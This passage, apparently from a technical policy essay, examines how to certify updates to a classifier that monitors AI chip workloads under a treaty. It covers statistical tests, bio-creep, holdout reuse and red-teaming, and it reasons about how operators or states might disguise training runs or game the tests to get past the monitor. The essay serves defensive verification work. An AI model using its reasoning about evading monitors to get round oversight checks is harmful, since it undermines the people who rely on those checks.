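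Engineers can check the comparison itself by running it on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, which compare samples known to differ. For a classifier, the null test could compare two refits on the same data with different random seeds. The positive control could be a version that engineers have weakened by leaving out a strategy family. If the comparison failed to detect the weakened version, a pass would be weak evidence that a new version had not got worse.

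### Finding no difference isn't enough

Researchers often compare two classifiers with McNemar's test, which also uses only the cases on which they disagree, as the review *TRIAGE* explains. The test measures the evidence against the assumption that the two are equally good. The update to the medical program Fibresolve corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time, so the result is not strong evidence of an improvement.

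McNemar's test is a poor basis for approving a new version, because it rarely finds a significant difference when the sample is small enough. Suppose a certifier tries both versions on 100 disguised runs, and the new version misses two that the old one detected. The detection rate has fallen by two percentage points, but with only two disagreements the test can't reach significance. Certifiers should require evidence that the loss is small, and reject the version if there are too few runs to provide it.

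*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, classifies updates that come from new training data. An update counts as major if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Otherwise the maker can manage the change itself. The fixed baseline is a strength, because a series of unregistered changes can't move it. But on its own the rule gives makers a reason to test on few patients, since a small test is less likely to show a significant difference. A treaty with the same rule would encourage small tests too.

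### Ten groups need more than ten times the runs

Separate limits for each country and each kind of permitted work make passing much harder, even for a good version. If a version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all ten is 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing in all ten, it needs a 97.8% chance in each group. That raises the requirement from 1,240 runs per group to about 2,700, or about 27,000 across all ten.

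27,000 five-minute runs take about 2,200 GPU-hours, or about a day on 100 chips. The certifiers could also reuse stored recordings. But if they have only 51 variants, a test of that size would use each one more than 500 times, and the result would mainly show how well the classifier handles those 51. Permitted work is easier to vary, because operators already run many different models and programs.

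For the same reason, the treaty shouldn't define groups too finely. A hundred groups would keep an average from hiding errors on less common kinds of work, but a good update could fail by chance in one of them. Certifiers might set strict limits for the largest groups and check the rest only for large changes. For example, one version of a classifier flagged all prompt processing, and certifiers wouldn't need thousands of runs to notice a false-alarm rate of 100%.

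### Small losses that add up

A classifier can get worse gradually if certifiers compare each version only with the previous one. If they tolerate a loss of one percentage point per update, twelve monthly updates could reduce detection from 98% to 86%.

A loss of exactly 12 points is unlikely, because the test approves a version that is a full point worse only 5% of the time. Smaller losses per version are the greater danger. In the example with 1,240 runs, a version that is half a point worse passes about 34% of the time. If engineers submitted 35 such versions, each half a point worse than the latest approved one, about 12 would pass, and detection would fall by about six points. This could happen without anyone intending it, since each update might fix an urgent gap but slightly worsen detection elsewhere.

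Drug regulators call such a decline bio-creep. It can happen because a new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and then serve as the comparison for the next. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software to compare six approval policies. A new version had to be better at either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients, and at most five percentage points worse at the other.

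| Policy | What a new version must do | Final accuracy, proposals slowly worsen | Final accuracy, proposals improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 0.71 |
| Reset | Pass against the last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | Pass against the original | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BAC | Pass against every approved version, with a cap on expected bad approvals | 0.78 | 0.80 |
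| BABR | The same, with a larger allowance after proven improvements | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The accuracy figures average the rates for sick and healthy patients over 50 repetitions. In the simulation with slowly worsening proposals, each new version lowered one rate by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which rate fell, so each change looked like a fair trade. Under Reset, about nine updates passed, and both rates fell by about seven points.

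Comparing each new version with the original prevented that decline, but a classifier that has become much better than the original can lose most of its gain and still pass. When proposals first improved and then alternated between decline and improvement, Baseline approved 43 versions, counting the original, and ended five points below the stricter policies. A treaty should therefore keep the original as a permanent minimum and also compare each new version with the best one approved so far.

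Strict policies delay improvements. When the proposals improved quickly, all the policies that allowed updates ended at an accuracy of about 0.80, but BAC and BABR took longer to reach it. Their average accuracy over the whole period was 0.75 to 0.76, compared with 0.79 for approving everything. Under a treaty, that delay would leave known gaps open for longer.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantees assume the ranking of versions stays roughly the same over time. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change repeatedly, BAC ended at 0.63, while the original version reached 0.77 without updates. Evaders could easily cause such changes, because the version that works best against this year's disguise may not work best against next year's. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit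 errors when the data change. Feng and colleagues suggest another remedy, a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A workload classifier would need more frequent reviews if evasions changed faster than that.

### How a reused test set loses its value

If a version fails, engineers change it and try again, and the version that finally passes may simply suit the particular recordings in the test. This can happen even if nobody sees the recordings, because engineers who see the results inevitably learn from them.

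In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could be better than 50%. They used half the examples for fitting and half for testing. From the attributes that seemed useful in both halves, they picked the 500 that seemed most useful in the first half and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test half because they had also used that half to choose the attributes.

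An engineer who tried a hundred new features on the secret recordings and kept those that seemed to help would make the same mistake. To prevent it, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a program that stands between the engineers and the test data:

1. The engineers submit a version, and the program measures its score on both the training data and the secret test data.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The engineers learn only that the score holds up.
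3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the test score with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the engineers need new test data.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. But with that experiment's threshold, reported scores could be off by up to four percentage points, which is too much for a treaty that allows a loss of only one point. Reducing the error to one point would take roughly 16 times as much test data.

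*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. An ordinary leaderboard gives every entry a precise score. A contestant can exploit this by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that happen to get more than half the answers right, and combining them by majority vote. The combined entry rises on the leaderboard even though it predicts no better than chance on new data. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The error from k submissions then grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of k, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of k.

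Reuse isn't always this harmful. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries from a real competition on photo quality and found little sign that contestants had overfitted the leaderboard. Engineers who make a few sensible changes between tests probably do less damage than an attacker who submits random answers. But some people who see a treaty's test results would work for governments that also operate the monitored chips, and these people might want a version that passes the tests but misses one particular evasion.

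A limit on attempts also has to apply to all parties combined. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one contestant uses several accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If two governments and a technical body each had a separate limit, they could similarly pool what they learned.

### Budgets for tests

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much data a test set needs if engineers will use it a fixed number of times. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − q, the number of labelled cases is

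n = ln(K/q) / (2ε²),

where K is the number of different versions that the test might have to measure. If the engineers learn nothing until all 32 tests are over, K is 32. If they learn after each test whether the version passed, their next version can depend on the answers so far. Because 32 pass-or-fail answers can form 2^32 sequences, the formula uses K = 2^32. The next table assumes an error of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability.

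| What the engineers learn | Cases needed | When the set must be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 63,000 | After 32 tests |
| Pass or fail after every test | 157,000 | After 32 tests |
| Each failure, and the first pass | 63,000 | After the first pass, or 32 tests |

The last arrangement suits a treaty best. Engineers need to know when a version fails, and approvals would be rare enough that making a new test set for each one seems feasible. Engineers could then use the retired recordings to check new versions during development, as Renggli and colleagues suggest.

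These numbers are far above 1,240 because the chance of error over all 32 tests is limited to 0.01%, and because the formula works for any pair of versions, however much they differ. If a new version may change at most 10% of the old one's results, the requirement for 32 tests without feedback falls from 267,000 to 29,000 cases for a comparison of two versions. Testers then need to label only the cases on which the versions disagree, about 2,200 for each new version.

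That saving would matter most for permitted work, where an inspector may have to re-run a job to confirm its label. The method can show that the new version is no worse than the old one, but it can't detect violations that both miss. If both versions accept a disguised training run as inference, they agree, so nobody checks the label.

### Rules a treaty could adopt

The technical body could turn these results into four rules:

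- Certifiers keep the original version's results as a permanent minimum for every group, and compare each new version with both the original and the best version approved so far. They raise the minimum if a full review shows a lasting improvement, but never lower it without the governments' consent.
- The final test uses secret recordings, and certifiers replace them after every approval. They never use those recordings to choose features or thresholds.
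- All parties share one budget of attempts for each update. If ten versions that are each a full point worse took independent tests, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. With three attempts, it is 14%. To keep the total at 5%, certifiers would need about 1,760 runs per attempt instead of 1,240.
- A red team with a copy of the new version attacks it before approval, and its successful attacks join the permanent collection of known evasions.

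Keeping the test recordings secret is difficult if both governments have to trust them. Each government could contribute half. Before receiving the new version, each gives the other a digest of its recordings, so it can't later pick the ones most likely to make the version fail. After the decision, both sides disclose their recordings and check the labels. A government could still sabotage an update by including mislabelled recordings, but the other side would discover this then and could demand a new test.

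The red team must use new attacks for each version because old attacks become part of the training data. Rahman and Tajdari's repaired classifiers detected every disguise they had been fitted to, so detecting old attacks would show only that the repair worked, not how long it would take to evade the new version.

### Evasions nobody has thought of

All the calculations above assume that cases are drawn at random from a known pool, but a cheat would choose whichever disguise worked in private tests. Suppose a classifier misses 14% of all possible strategy families, the upper bound after detecting all 20 families tested. An operator who tries five independent ideas has a 53% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who tries ten has a 78% chance. A low miss rate across families therefore doesn't imply a low chance of successful cheating.

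The pool may also not represent the disguises that real evaders would use. Rahman and Tajdari expect real evaders to try tactics that they can't anticipate, and a disguise written in low-level code for the chip might have little in common with any of the 20 families. More recordings of the existing families would make the measured detection rate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the classifier can detect such a disguise.

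Certifiers can still report how much effort a red team put into evading the classifier. They might record, for instance, that six specialists with a copy of the classifier and 2,000 GPU-hours found no way to disguise a workload for more than an hour. This isn't a detection rate, which governments can't agree on for evasions that no one has invented, and a state could field a much larger team. But two governments can agree on the red team's minimum size and access.
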